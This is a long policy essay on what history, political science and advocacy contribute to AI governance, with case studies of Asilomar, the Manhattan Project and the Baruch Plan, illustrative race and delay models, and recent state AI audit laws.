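| The danger is new | Partly: new organisms, but familiar kinds of harm | Yes |
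| Few leading scientists are worried | No | Yes |
| The prediction is complex | Yes | Yes |
| The response helps only against this danger | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety | Partly: it could also have encouraged nuclear research |
| People get little feedback | Yes | Yes |
| Action begins at least 15 years ahead | No | Plausibly, though the bomb came after 11 |

Asilomar is weak evidence that early action works. Scientists were ready to run the experiments, and David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that people spent little time on dangers more than five years away. The scientists leading the effort were also among the most respected in their field, and three of the five organisers won Nobel Prizes.

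It is also unclear whether the conference prevented any harm, because the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. Grace considers what would have happened if they had been real. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes about once a month and better procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. The procedures would prevent half the harm if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, they would only delay that by about a month.

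The conference is more useful as evidence about how scientists come to restrain themselves. The law professor Roger Dworkin spoke on the last night about what might happen to researchers whose work harmed someone. His talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day. Many also wanted to act before the government regulated them. Companies followed the rules although nothing obliged them to. But several participants noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were dangerous. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that such a consensus would be harder to reach today because competition and commercial pressure are stronger and research fields are larger; all three reasons apply to AI.

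### One success in five

Suppose a researcher finds five past efforts that closely resemble AI safety work and judges that one succeeded. The observed success rate is 20%, but the true rate could be very different. To see how different, assume that before looking at the cases one considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. For any success rate *p*, the chance of getting one success and four failures is proportional to

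*p*(1 − *p*)⁴

After seeing the cases, we should give each possible success rate a probability proportional to this figure. The middle 90% of the resulting distribution runs from about 6% to 58%. So a funder who has read all five studies still can't tell whether such efforts nearly always fail or succeed more than half the time.

This range is also valid only if all five cases are comparable and the researcher classified them correctly. If the success turns out not to be comparable, leaving four failures, the range becomes about 1% to 45%. If one of the failures was really a success, it becomes 15% to 73%. Szilárd's record shows how easily a case can be misclassified. His patent failed, his secrecy campaign worked for a while, and his letter got the president's attention but may have changed nothing important. He could count as zero, one or two successes, depending on the definition of success.

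More cases would narrow the range; ten successes in fifty would give about 13% to 31%. But AI Impacts searched for efforts with the six features and lists only four relatively good examples. Three are Szilárd's patent, secrecy campaign and letter, which involve the same man and danger, and largely the same circumstances. The fourth is *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells that describes nuclear weapons, and AI Impacts isn't sure that Wells meant it as a warning. AI Impacts also asks whether successes are scarce because such efforts fail or because few people try. Only the first explanation would be a reason for pessimism about AI safety.

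Fame can also distort the sample. If 10 of 100 efforts to prevent a disaster succeed, and historians write about 8 of the successes but only 9 of the 90 failures, a reader will find 17 cases and a success rate of 47%, when the true rate is 10%. The bias can run the other way too, since a danger that people averted early and quietly may leave no record. Grace notes a similar problem within the Asilomar case. The main actions achieved their immediate goals, but she had chosen them after the fact because they were important.

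Historians can avoid some of this by counting every case of a well-defined kind. Hymans, for example, finds that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects launched since 1970 have definitively failed, and argues that rulers often undermine the professionalism of their own scientists and engineers. No one has as firm a figure for AI safety. But his figure covers governments trying to build a weapon, and there is no comparable list of people trying to prevent a catastrophe 15 years in advance.

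A small sample is more useful against a claim that something is impossible. If someone says that scientists will never interrupt promising research because of an unproven danger, Asilomar is a counterexample. A weaker claim can survive one counterexample but should lose some support. For example, one success in five cases is about 8.5 times as likely if the true success rate is 20% as if it is 1%. Close study of even a single case can also show how an effort succeeds or fails.

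### The scientists and the statesmen

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis studied why the scientists of the Manhattan Project had so little influence over the bomb they built. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews their report and quotes its main conclusion: "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker." On this view, expertise, prestige, good arguments and even access to leaders are not enough.

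The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had all four. In 1944 he urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project, hoping to build the trust needed to prevent an arms race. Churchill firmly opposed the idea. Roosevelt said he agreed with Bohr and was optimistic about cooperation. The next month the two leaders met and secretly agreed to keep the project hidden, continue developing nuclear weapons after the war, and put Bohr under surveillance.

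Szilárd did no better when he tried to stop the use of the bomb on Japanese cities. In May 1945 he met Robert Oppenheimer, who sat on the scientific panel advising the government, but Oppenheimer disagreed with him. Szilárd then drafted a petition to President Truman, which probably never reached him.

Langosco accepts only the weaker claim that people who want influence need to understand the institutions involved well. A commenter on his review thought Bohr and Szilárd failed because their task was so hard, and because officials regarded them as experts on building the bomb rather than on using it. He also pointed to bad luck, as Szilárd had just secured help in getting a memorandum to Roosevelt when he heard that the president had died. The commenter added that the scientists at Asilomar were no more influential than Bohr, but their aims were closer to the government's.

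The history of the bomb contains a counterexample to the strong claim. The British emissary who convinced Bush in 1941 had no authority over American research, yet he changed its course. Unlike Bohr, he was telling an official how to get something the official's government wanted. Bush had great authority and lobbied hard for international control of nuclear weapons, but he did not get it. These episodes suggest advisers succeed mainly when their advice serves a goal the decision maker already has. AI researchers can explain how to reach such a goal more easily than they can persuade a government to adopt a new one.

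### The Baruch Plan

The United States did eventually propose international control. In March 1946 a committee advised by Oppenheimer and other experts completed a plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal report. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, it relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and made important changes, including a demand that no country could veto enforcement. He presented his version at the United Nations in June. The Soviet Union responded with a rival plan, and by the end of the year the negotiations had failed.

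Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that removing any one of several obstacles would not have been enough. One obstacle was that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the Americans had to reveal anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the plan required it to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

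Inspection was another obstacle, because inspectors who could see enough to rule out a secret bomb programme would also have seen enough to make the Soviet Union feel exposed to attack. American officials were half-hearted as well. Many wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and many were sure that the American monopoly would last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to make up for it, but the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949.

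Some of the famous quarrels mattered less, including the one over the veto. Critics at the time pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could act whether or not it had a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. This judgement can't be tested, and they acknowledge that they had much less evidence about the Soviet side than the American. They also warn that the episode is a single observation, and advise readers to study how people formed beliefs and made choices during it rather than treat the outcome as evidence that such plans fail.

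This advice is worth following because people draw different lessons from the same outcome. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), an essay about AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly on a dangerous technology. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, takes the failure as a sign of how strongly countries resist giving up sovereignty, and cites the later SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate. Zaidi and Dafoe stress that such a radical proposal became official American policy at all. None of these readings is unreasonable, but we can't choose between them from the outcome alone. The inspection problem is more useful to someone drafting an AI treaty, because it shows that the treaty will need a way to check a rival's AI systems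 without learning too many of its other secrets.

### Is AI like nuclear weapons?

These lessons apply to AI only if it resembles nuclear weapons in the relevant ways. Ord (2022) recommends the atomic bomb's development as a case study because people know so little about how later transformative technologies will develop. Zaidi and Dafoe see several useful similarities between AI and nuclear weapons: a powerful technology based on fast-moving science, widespread fear of an existential danger, great uncertainty about its effects, and rivalry between great powers.

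They also list many differences between AI and nuclear technology. Private companies lead the development of AI, while governments owned and paid for early nuclear technology. AI is already an important part of the economy, and the barriers to building it are lower. Nuclear tests are easier to detect. Once a country can certainly retaliate after an attack, further nuclear weapons add little, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. The world had also seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki before the negotiations began.

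The debate continued in February 2026 at a Washington meeting of more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and other organisations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that they found the comparison informative but incomplete. In an essay for the meeting, the nuclear policy researcher Ankit Panda compares computing power with the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. Inspectors can say in advance roughly how much of those materials matters and can account for it. Nobody can set an equally clear limit for computing power, because data, training methods and system design also affect how dangerous an AI system is. Panda thinks AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" and could spread gradually, as electricity and aviation did.

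Choosing electricity as the comparison would change the lessons, since nobody tried to put electricity under international control. No single comparison is correct, because a case can resemble AI in one respect and differ in another. Nuclear history is a poor guide to how inspectors could monitor AI, because the two technologies are made so differently. It is a better guide to how leaders treat scientists who bring unwelcome advice, which depends more on the leaders than on the technology. Panda himself gives a similar example, in which intelligence agencies disagreed about when the Soviet Union would get the bomb, and Truman seems to have doubted that it had one well after the 1949 test. A government could likewise be slow to believe that a rival had made a breakthrough in AI.

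### Has it changed any decisions?

Policymakers already reason from nuclear history, whether or not historians help them. Participants at the Washington meeting said that people in Washington often invoke the Manhattan Project as the model for AI. Several objected that this comparison leaves out the most important fact about AI today, that the government is not the main builder and can't manage the danger through secrecy and direct control. Correcting such a comparison could be valuable even if doing so yields no success rate, because an official who believes the comparison may choose the wrong policy.

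Historians have tried to help policymakers before. After the first SALT agreements in 1972, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* recounted the plan's failure in order to help the United States prepare for the next round of talks. More recent work has reached people close to AI policy. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* reprints parts of Zaidi and Dafoe's paper. Panda drew some of his ideas from Iskander Rehman's November 2025 essay on AI and nuclear deterrence, and his account of Truman's doubts from a book Wellerstein published the same year. A senator and a representative also contributed to the Washington meeting.

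This evidence shows that people read and discuss historical work, but not that it changed anyone's decisions. The Federation of American Scientists presents its policy options, such as clear limits on AI in nuclear launch decisions, "for discussion purposes". MIRI commissioned Sinick's inquiry and both of Grace's studies, but it attributed its turn to policy to shorter timelines and a more receptive public, not to their findings.

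A funder could test the effect of historical work fairly cheaply. For example, half of a group of officials could read an accurate account of the Baruch negotiations before a simulated crisis over AI, while the other half read something unrelated. If both halves made the same choices, the funder would have reason to doubt that another case study would do much good.

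## What do political science and policy research contribute?

Unlike historians, political scientists who work on AI mostly study choices that leaders have yet to make, such as whether to race a rival or what to demand of a company before it releases a system. They produce models of competition between states and companies, designs for checking that people keep their agreements, draft rules, and forecasts of how officials will react.

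A model of competition can show what drives people into a race. In *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser (2013) quotes the economist James Miller, who feared that the American and Chinese militaries might rush to build superhuman AI even if both knew that haste could destroy the world. Whether they would rush depends largely on how bad it would be to come second.

To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if both states go slowly, 20% if one hurries and 30% if both do. States moving at the same speed have an even chance of finishing first, while a state that hurries alone has an 80% chance. A state scores 1 for finishing first safely and 0 for a catastrophe. The table gives each state's expected score.

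| | Second place is worth 0 | Second place is worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 0.45 each | 0.81 each |
| One hurries | 0.64 for the one that hurries, 0.16 for the other | 0.77 for the one that hurries, 0.67 for the other |
| Both hurry | 0.35 each | 0.63 each |

If second place is worth nothing, each state does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so both hurry and both end up worse off. If second place is worth 80% as much as first, each does better by going slowly. The change comes at about two-thirds. The economist Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions extreme but did not explain why. In this version, the questionable assumption is that the winner takes everything. A negotiator could then look for ways to make losing less frightening. In 2020, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, worked on a similar idea for companies, a "windfall clause" under which they would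 promise in advance to share any extremely large profits.

Researchers can also use models to challenge accepted views. Many scholars have argued that states are worse off when attacking is easier than defending, because they arm, strike pre-emptively and fight. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a paper listed by GovAI, argues instead for a U-shaped relationship, in which states do worse at first and then better as attackers gain an advantage.

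Verification research examines how to inspect a rival without learning too many of its other secrets, a problem that helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. In AI, a government might want to confirm that a foreign laboratory is respecting a limit, or an auditor might want to check a company's safety claims. Drafters then turn the verification method into rules that specify who must submit to an audit, how often, and what happens if they refuse.

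### Answers or experts

Allan Dafoe, who wrote GovAI's 2020 annual report and co-wrote the study of the Baruch Plan, thinks written answers are the smaller part of what this research produces. In *AI Governance* (2020), he uses a two-stage model in which researchers first build assets, and someone such as a chief executive, general or diplomat later draws on them to make a decision. The assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also competent advisers and the connections that get those advisers heard.

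On what Dafoe calls the product model, research is valuable because it answers a specific question. Vaccine research during the COVID-19 pandemic fits this model, since everyone knew what a successful vaccine would do. On the field-building model, research is valuable mainly because it trains people, gives them authority and connects them with one another. Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than the written product. He thinks the product matters more in AI safety research, but still provides less than half of the value.

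His reason is that nobody can foresee the details of the decision. He predicts that any plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead will almost certainly fail, though its writers will have learned a great deal. Wells and Szilárd foresaw some of the dangers of nuclear weapons decades early, but the negotiations of 1945–46 depended on espionage, events in Eastern Europe, the rules of the United Nations and the characters of Truman, Stalin and Baruch. An adviser who wanted to help needed to know about many of these things, adapt quickly, and be trusted by someone involved in the negotiations.

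The two models call for different measures of success. A funder can judge a product by whether the researchers answered the question, whether anyone adopted the answer and whether it worked. The funder has to judge a body of experts by whether officials consult them and whether their advice is good when a decision comes. That second test may take decades, and in the meantime researchers in a weak field could excuse any lack of results by saying that their advice had not been needed yet. For earlier evidence, a funder could run simulated crises or check whether people trained in the field go on to influential jobs.

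Counting publications would favour technical work. If products such as papers provide 20% of the value of governance research and 40% of the value of safety research, a funder who counts only products undervalues governance research fivefold and safety research by a factor of 2.5. This halves the value of governance relative to safety, which is enough to reverse many close rankings. But the 20% rests on Dafoe's own guess that the other 80% of the value lies elsewhere, and he was building such a field. GovAI's report for 2020 lists two major reports and 15 academic publications, along with a core team of nine researchers and a network of 21 affiliates and collaborators. Dafoe sees no contradiction between producing papers and developing experts, because he thinks that trying to write good papers may be the best way to produce good experts.

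He also accepts that the product model fits better once a problem becomes urgent and someone needs a written solution, such as a constitution for a new institution. Products should therefore account for more of the research's value as governments start to legislate.

The range of expertise needed depends on which risks one expects. Someone who expects a single superintelligent system to appear suddenly will want researchers to concentrate on the few groups likely to build it. Dafoe also considers AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the combustion engine. The engine contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change, and persuading one inventor to be more careful would not have prevented them. If AI raises existential risk in this way, for example by upsetting the balance of military power, scholars of war, trade and democracy have more to contribute than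 they would if the risk depended on one laboratory.

### Would leaders manage without help?

All this work is unnecessary if leaders would handle the danger well anyway. In 2013 Muehlhauser asked whether the world's elite decision-makers could be trusted to navigate the arrival of human-level AI without special efforts by people already worried about it. He set out an argument for hope, whose basic structure he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, though neither man necessarily endorsed it:

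1. Visible signs will probably precede very capable AI.
2. If leaders see such signs, they will probably take safety measures.
3. If they take safety measures, things will go well.

This did little to reassure Muehlhauser, whose answer to the question in *Elites and AI* was "probably not". He put the chance of no visible signs at more than 10%, observed that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and expected their measures to be insufficient.

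The opinions he collected there were mixed. Sinick was optimistic, partly because even leaders who don't care about the far future would want to avoid a global catastrophe. In Christiano's main scenario, governments would become more concerned as human-level AI visibly approached. Dai expected a last-minute attempt to slow AI down, probably too late to matter. Muehlhauser warned that these people didn't represent any particular group, and a reader wondered whether any of them had met politicians.

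Events since then have mostly supported the first premise. Astra's developer has placed the model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and AI systems have caused public incidents. The second premise has held up better in American states than in Washington. California and New York passed laws on the most powerful AI models in 2025. Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315, which passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to CBS News' *Pritzker to sign Illinois bill aimed at artificial intelligence accountability*. When Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Christiano's forecast looks good so far, but the scramble Dai described could still happen.

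The third premise remains untested, and it matters a great deal because leaders who see the danger and want to act can still choose measures that don't work. Suppose someone in 2013 had given the three premises probabilities of 90%, 70% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier ones held. The chance of a good outcome by this route would have been about 32%. Becoming certain of the first premise would have raised it only to 35%, and becoming certain of the second as well would have raised it to 50%.

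Distrust of leaders alone is therefore not a reason to fund policy research. If better research raises the third probability by one percentage point, the chance of success rises by 0.7 points when leaders are 70% likely to act, but by only 0.1 points when they are 10% likely to act. Research does the most good when leaders are willing to act but likely to choose badly. If they are unwilling, someone has to persuade them first.

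### Researchers and advocates

In his series *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), Jason Green-Lowe argues that AI governance has far too few advocates. Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. He used the public websites and LinkedIn pages of relevant organisations to classify people, mainly by job title. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

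The count is rough because Green-Lowe made quick judgements about who belonged in the field. Outsiders can't easily check it, since he kept the list semi-private because some organisations value discretion. He left out the ten people at his own organisation, but even if all ten were advocates, the ratio would still be about 3.1 to one. Some researchers also brief officials, but he calculated that if they all spent a tenth of their time on this and were half as effective as professionals, the ratio would still be almost three to one.

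He thinks this is the wrong way round because research helps only through other people. Officials who make and enforce rules can change AI companies' incentives directly. Advocates are one step away from that direct influence, people who draft laws are two, commentators on other people's proposals are three, and theorists are four. Research that supports advocates achieves more when there are more of them, so a paper that makes them 5% more effective achieves little when there are fewer than 60.

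In a simple model, influence is proportional to *A* × *R*ᵏ, where *A* is the number of advocates, *R* is the number of researchers and *k* measures how much research adds. For a fixed total number of people, the best ratio of researchers to advocates is then *k*. The current ratio of 3.6 is right only if 1% more researchers would add as much influence as 3.6% more advocates. If *k* is one half, the field should have two advocates for every researcher, and moving people to reach that ratio would roughly double its influence.

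The formula assumes that influence is always good. If advocates ask for the wrong law, doubling their number may double the harm, and research is one way to find out that a law is wrong. One reader of the series agreed with its main points but thought research was still very important because the field lacked good enough answers. Researchers moved into lobbying may also be bad at it, so Rozendal and colleagues' warning about clumsy approaches to policy makers applies here too. Green-Lowe agrees that research and lobbying call for different talents but believes that many researchers could learn to lobby.

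Dafoe's account suggests another reply, that research can give an adviser the authority to be heard. Green-Lowe accepts that research can add credibility and create useful connections, but he thinks another person meeting with policymakers would help more. His own meetings give this view some support. In December 2024, people in at least five congressional offices were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers' staff. In 2025, a member of Congress didn't know that people can't normally tell how a language model reaches its answers. Correcting such gaps doesn't require new research, though a handful of meetings can't show how common they are.

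It is harder to say what correcting them achieves. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, an April 2025 LessWrong post, cites a "33% conversion rate" in getting people to take extinction risks from AI seriously, achieved without an existing political network. But an official can take a danger seriously and still vote against bills that address it. A sceptical reader replied that about 15% of the site's submissions already dealt with governance and outreach. That shows interest in the subject, but not how many people work on it or whether they do research or advocacy.

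Green-Lowe wants funders to move money to advocacy now. He blames the imbalance partly on the funders, who he says mostly employ academic researchers as grant-makers and assess applications too informally, and he asks them to hire people with experience of politics and mainstream philanthropy. He had an obvious interest, because the series opened with an appeal for donations to his own organisation, which most institutional donors in AI safety had declined to fund. His argument is still reasonable where finished proposals have no one to promote them, and he devotes a whole post to these "orphaned" policies. It is weaker where officials are ready to act but have no workable proposal.

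### An argument in the government's own terms

Some scholars base their arguments on rules that officials already follow. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the American government should spend much more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations don't matter. They use cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies apply to road safety and pollution.

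They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Relying mainly on Ord's estimates, they put the risk from the three sources at about 17% over a century, or 1.85% per decade. They then propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that it would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

1. At least five-ninths of people would die in such a catastrophe, so the package saves about 180,000 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
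2. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit comes only after ten years and loses 7% of its value each year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even without counting people not yet born. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

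The weakest number is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at about 0.06 percentage points, so it would still be worth funding if the true reduction were a third smaller than they claim, but not if it were half as large. The calculation also provides little evidence about AI in particular, because more than 90% of their roughly $320 billion in itemised costs is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance.

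Shulman and Thornley chose cost-benefit analysis for political reasons. If the loss of all future generations would be an overwhelming moral catastrophe, as many people worried about existential risk believe, then governments should accept huge costs today for tiny reductions in risk, but voters would reject that. They think a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much and could pass. This fits the history of the bomb, in which advisers did best when they served a goal the official already had.

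But if American officials are underspending by their own rules, the reason may be political rather than ignorance of the calculation. Preventing catastrophes wins few votes, and its successes are invisible. As Green-Lowe points out, someone would still have to take the argument to Congress. The chapter also gives reason to doubt that leaders will manage unaided, since it describes a failure to protect even the people who elect them.

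### Where did an audit rule come from?

Independent auditing of AI developers is an idea from research that Illinois has made law. Senate Bill 315 requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to pay for a yearly audit by an independent third party. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) reports that the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start in January 2028. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also lists duties to give auditors access and to report, retain and publish results.

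Illinois's main addition is the audit clause. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions and enforcement mechanisms in the Illinois, California and New York laws as nearly identical. The earlier laws relied mostly on companies' own disclosures, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the clause as a move towards independent verification. Sources disagree about how new the clause is. WTOP News reports that New York's version required a single audit when a developer first became large enough to qualify, whereas Latham & Watkins find nothing comparable in New York or California.

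The law can be traced back to these statutes, but its origins before them are unclear. Researchers were working on the general idea years earlier. In 2020 Dafoe pointed to work on verifying claims about AI systems as a possible aid to international coordination, and GovAI listed trustworthy AI development among that year's topics. It is therefore plausible that research influenced the law, but press reports and legal commentary on the Illinois law don't attribute the audit clause to any particular study. When Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, defended it, he cited a mass shooting that he called AI-inspired, an attack on a water utility, and Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had called too powerful a cyberweapon to release. To establish whether research shaped the clause, a historian would need the drafts, the committee testimony and interviews with the people who wrote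 it.

A funder using the product model can't credit any paper with this provision. On the field-building model, the provision could still count as a success if people trained in AI governance advised the drafters, but again someone would have to find out whether they did. The law might also have passed without the papers or the trained advisers. Financial audits are a familiar requirement, and a legislator could easily have borrowed the idea from them.

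OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the law may have mattered more than any research. It suggests that they could accept the cost, and the law's demands are modest. According to CBS News, auditors check that a company complies with its own published safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The largest fine for a repeated violation is $3 million, at most 0.6% of a covered company's annual revenue.

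TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the clause would require private auditors to make "highly subjective" decisions. Policy researchers could help address that objection by writing criteria for judging whether a framework is adequate and whether a company has followed it, and by testing whether two auditors given the same evidence reach the same verdict. Dafoe thinks the product model works best for defined, urgent problems, and this is one of them. The first auditors will need the criteria by January 2028.

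## Can political change speed up or slow down AI development?

An audit like the one Illinois will require can show whether a company follows its own safety framework, but it doesn't by itself change how fast the company builds its next model. That pace depends on how much computing power the company can get, how quickly researchers improve the algorithms, and when executives decide to train and release a model. Governments can influence all three, but they can control computing power most easily because few companies make the chips, which fill very large buildings. Algorithms are the hardest to control because researchers who move abroad can take their ideas with them.

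### Turning a policy into months

Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power developers use to train their largest models normally grows fivefold each year, and that a policy limits this growth to threefold a year for two years. Computing power then grows ninefold instead of 25-fold, which leaves it lower by a factor of 25/9, or about 2.8. Once normal growth resumes, developers would need another ln(25/9)/ln(5) years, or about 7.6 months, to reach the 25-fold level.

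This overstates the delay, because algorithms improve too. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If efficiency triples every year, effective compute normally grows 15-fold, and developers make up the same factor in about 4.5 months. In general:

delay in years = *t* × ln(*g*/*s*) / ln(*g* × *a*)

Here *t* is how many years the policy lasts, *g* is the normal yearly growth in computing power, *s* is the growth under the policy, and *a* is the yearly improvement in algorithms.

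The formula leaves out any effect the policy may have on progress in algorithms. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a shortage could slow them down, but it could also push them to look harder for algorithms that need less of it.

| What happens to algorithms during the two years | Delay |
|---|---|
| They improve threefold a year, as before | 4.5 months |
| They improve only twofold a year, because researchers can run fewer experiments | 8.1 months |
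| They improve fourfold a year, because researchers work harder on efficiency | 2.0 months |

The example also assumes that a system's abilities depend only on effective compute, that the policy reaches every leading developer, and that growth afterwards returns only to its normal rate. The last assumption could easily be wrong. If developers save the money they couldn't spend, or stockpile chips that the policy kept idle, they may catch up soon after the policy ends. People who study AI risk call such a reserve an overhang. Rohin Shah doubted that slowing AI is wise partly because an overhang could make later progress more abrupt.

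A limit on growth adds about 2.3 months of delay for each year it stays in force. Postponing a single training run causes a one-time delay, at most as long as the postponement.

### Chips, money and electricity

Export controls reduce computing power only in the countries they target. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that data centres in Southeast Asia have increasingly rented computing power to Chinese customers since then. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tried to close this gap by requiring companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to get an American licence for the most advanced chips. The rule also covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

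Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. At the illustrative growth rates, losing that quarter and replacing none of it would set Chinese developers back about 1.3 months, and losing a third would set them back 1.8 months. The actual delay could be longer if the rented chips are the best ones they have for training, or shorter if they get chips in other ways, such as smuggling. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes the rule as a response to reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling.

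Slower progress in China doesn't mean slower progress overall. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants tighter controls partly because a longer American lead would give American companies time to develop their models more carefully, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). But a company could use that lead to make more money before slowing down, and the Chinese government could respond by spending more on its own chip industry.

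Subsidies speed up development, but they do little where private investors already spend heavily. By the same formula, if a government paid for 5% more computing power than companies would have bought anyway, development would be about a week faster. Subsidies matter more where investors are reluctant to spend, as they might be on a chip factory that would take many years to pay off. Withdrawing subsidies slows AI development only if companies depend on them.

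Companies also need land, permits and electricity for their data centres, which gives local voters some power. UA.News' *US Senator Sanders calls AI an emergency* reports a December speech in which Senator Bernie Sanders said that Americans had voted on 47 local initiatives about data centres in 2026 and had approved only one that supported building them. He didn't say how many of the 47 were proposals to build. A company that one county turns away can usually try another, so scattered refusals raise costs and cause some delay but don't limit how much companies can build overall. A national moratorium on new AI data centres, which Sanders and other lawmakers proposed earlier in the year, would have a much larger effect. Even then, American companies could rent computing power abroad, as Chinese companies have done.

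### Licences, audits and liability

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law that would combine audits with licences, which officials can refuse to grant. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and outside evaluators would have the same access as employees. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the government could block models it judged unsafe, and that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

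This waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It would delay progress by much less than 60 to 90 days, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model makes research 20% faster. During a 75-day wait, the company does 75 days of work at the old speed instead of the equivalent of 90, and it then needs 12.5 days at the new speed to catch up. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the same wait causes a delay of 37.5 days. The delay is therefore small while AI contributes little to research and grows as AI contributes more. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

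A few hours after Amodei's proposal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a different one in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and at the first threshold they would focus on whether people can monitor the model. A company could make a system more capable without improving its perplexity, for example by giving it better tools, so regulators would also need the other evaluations that OpenAI mentions.

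Rules of this kind could slow the wrong companies. Shah warned that restrictions might bind developers who talk openly about the danger, while others avoided them by claiming to build only useful tools. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, argues the opposite, that rules for leading developers let established companies write the law and shut out competitors. He also argues that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could stop a model. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account of the essay, quotes him.

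Liability slows a company by making it pay for accidents caused by rushing. Suppose a company would earn an extra $3 billion by releasing a model three months early, but doing so adds a 4% chance of an accident that causes $100 billion of damage. If it expects to pay for all the damage, releasing early costs it $4 billion on average, so it waits. But if the company is worth only $50 billion, it can't pay more than that, so the expected cost falls to $2 billion and it releases early. Liability is therefore weakest against the largest disasters, and it can't compensate anyone for human extinction. According to InfoCom, Amodei's proposal would keep companies liable for harm even if they followed the new safety rules. Without that provision, complying with a weak rule could protect a company from lawsuits that would otherwise make it more careful.

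### Public opinion

In 2022 Yudkowsky expected the public to be "toothless" against the heads of AI companies. Public opinion has since become a political force, though it has not produced a federal limit on AI development. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In December a new group called Irreplaceable began campaigning to halt all development of the most capable AI systems. It has a budget of at least a million dollars and models itself on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement.

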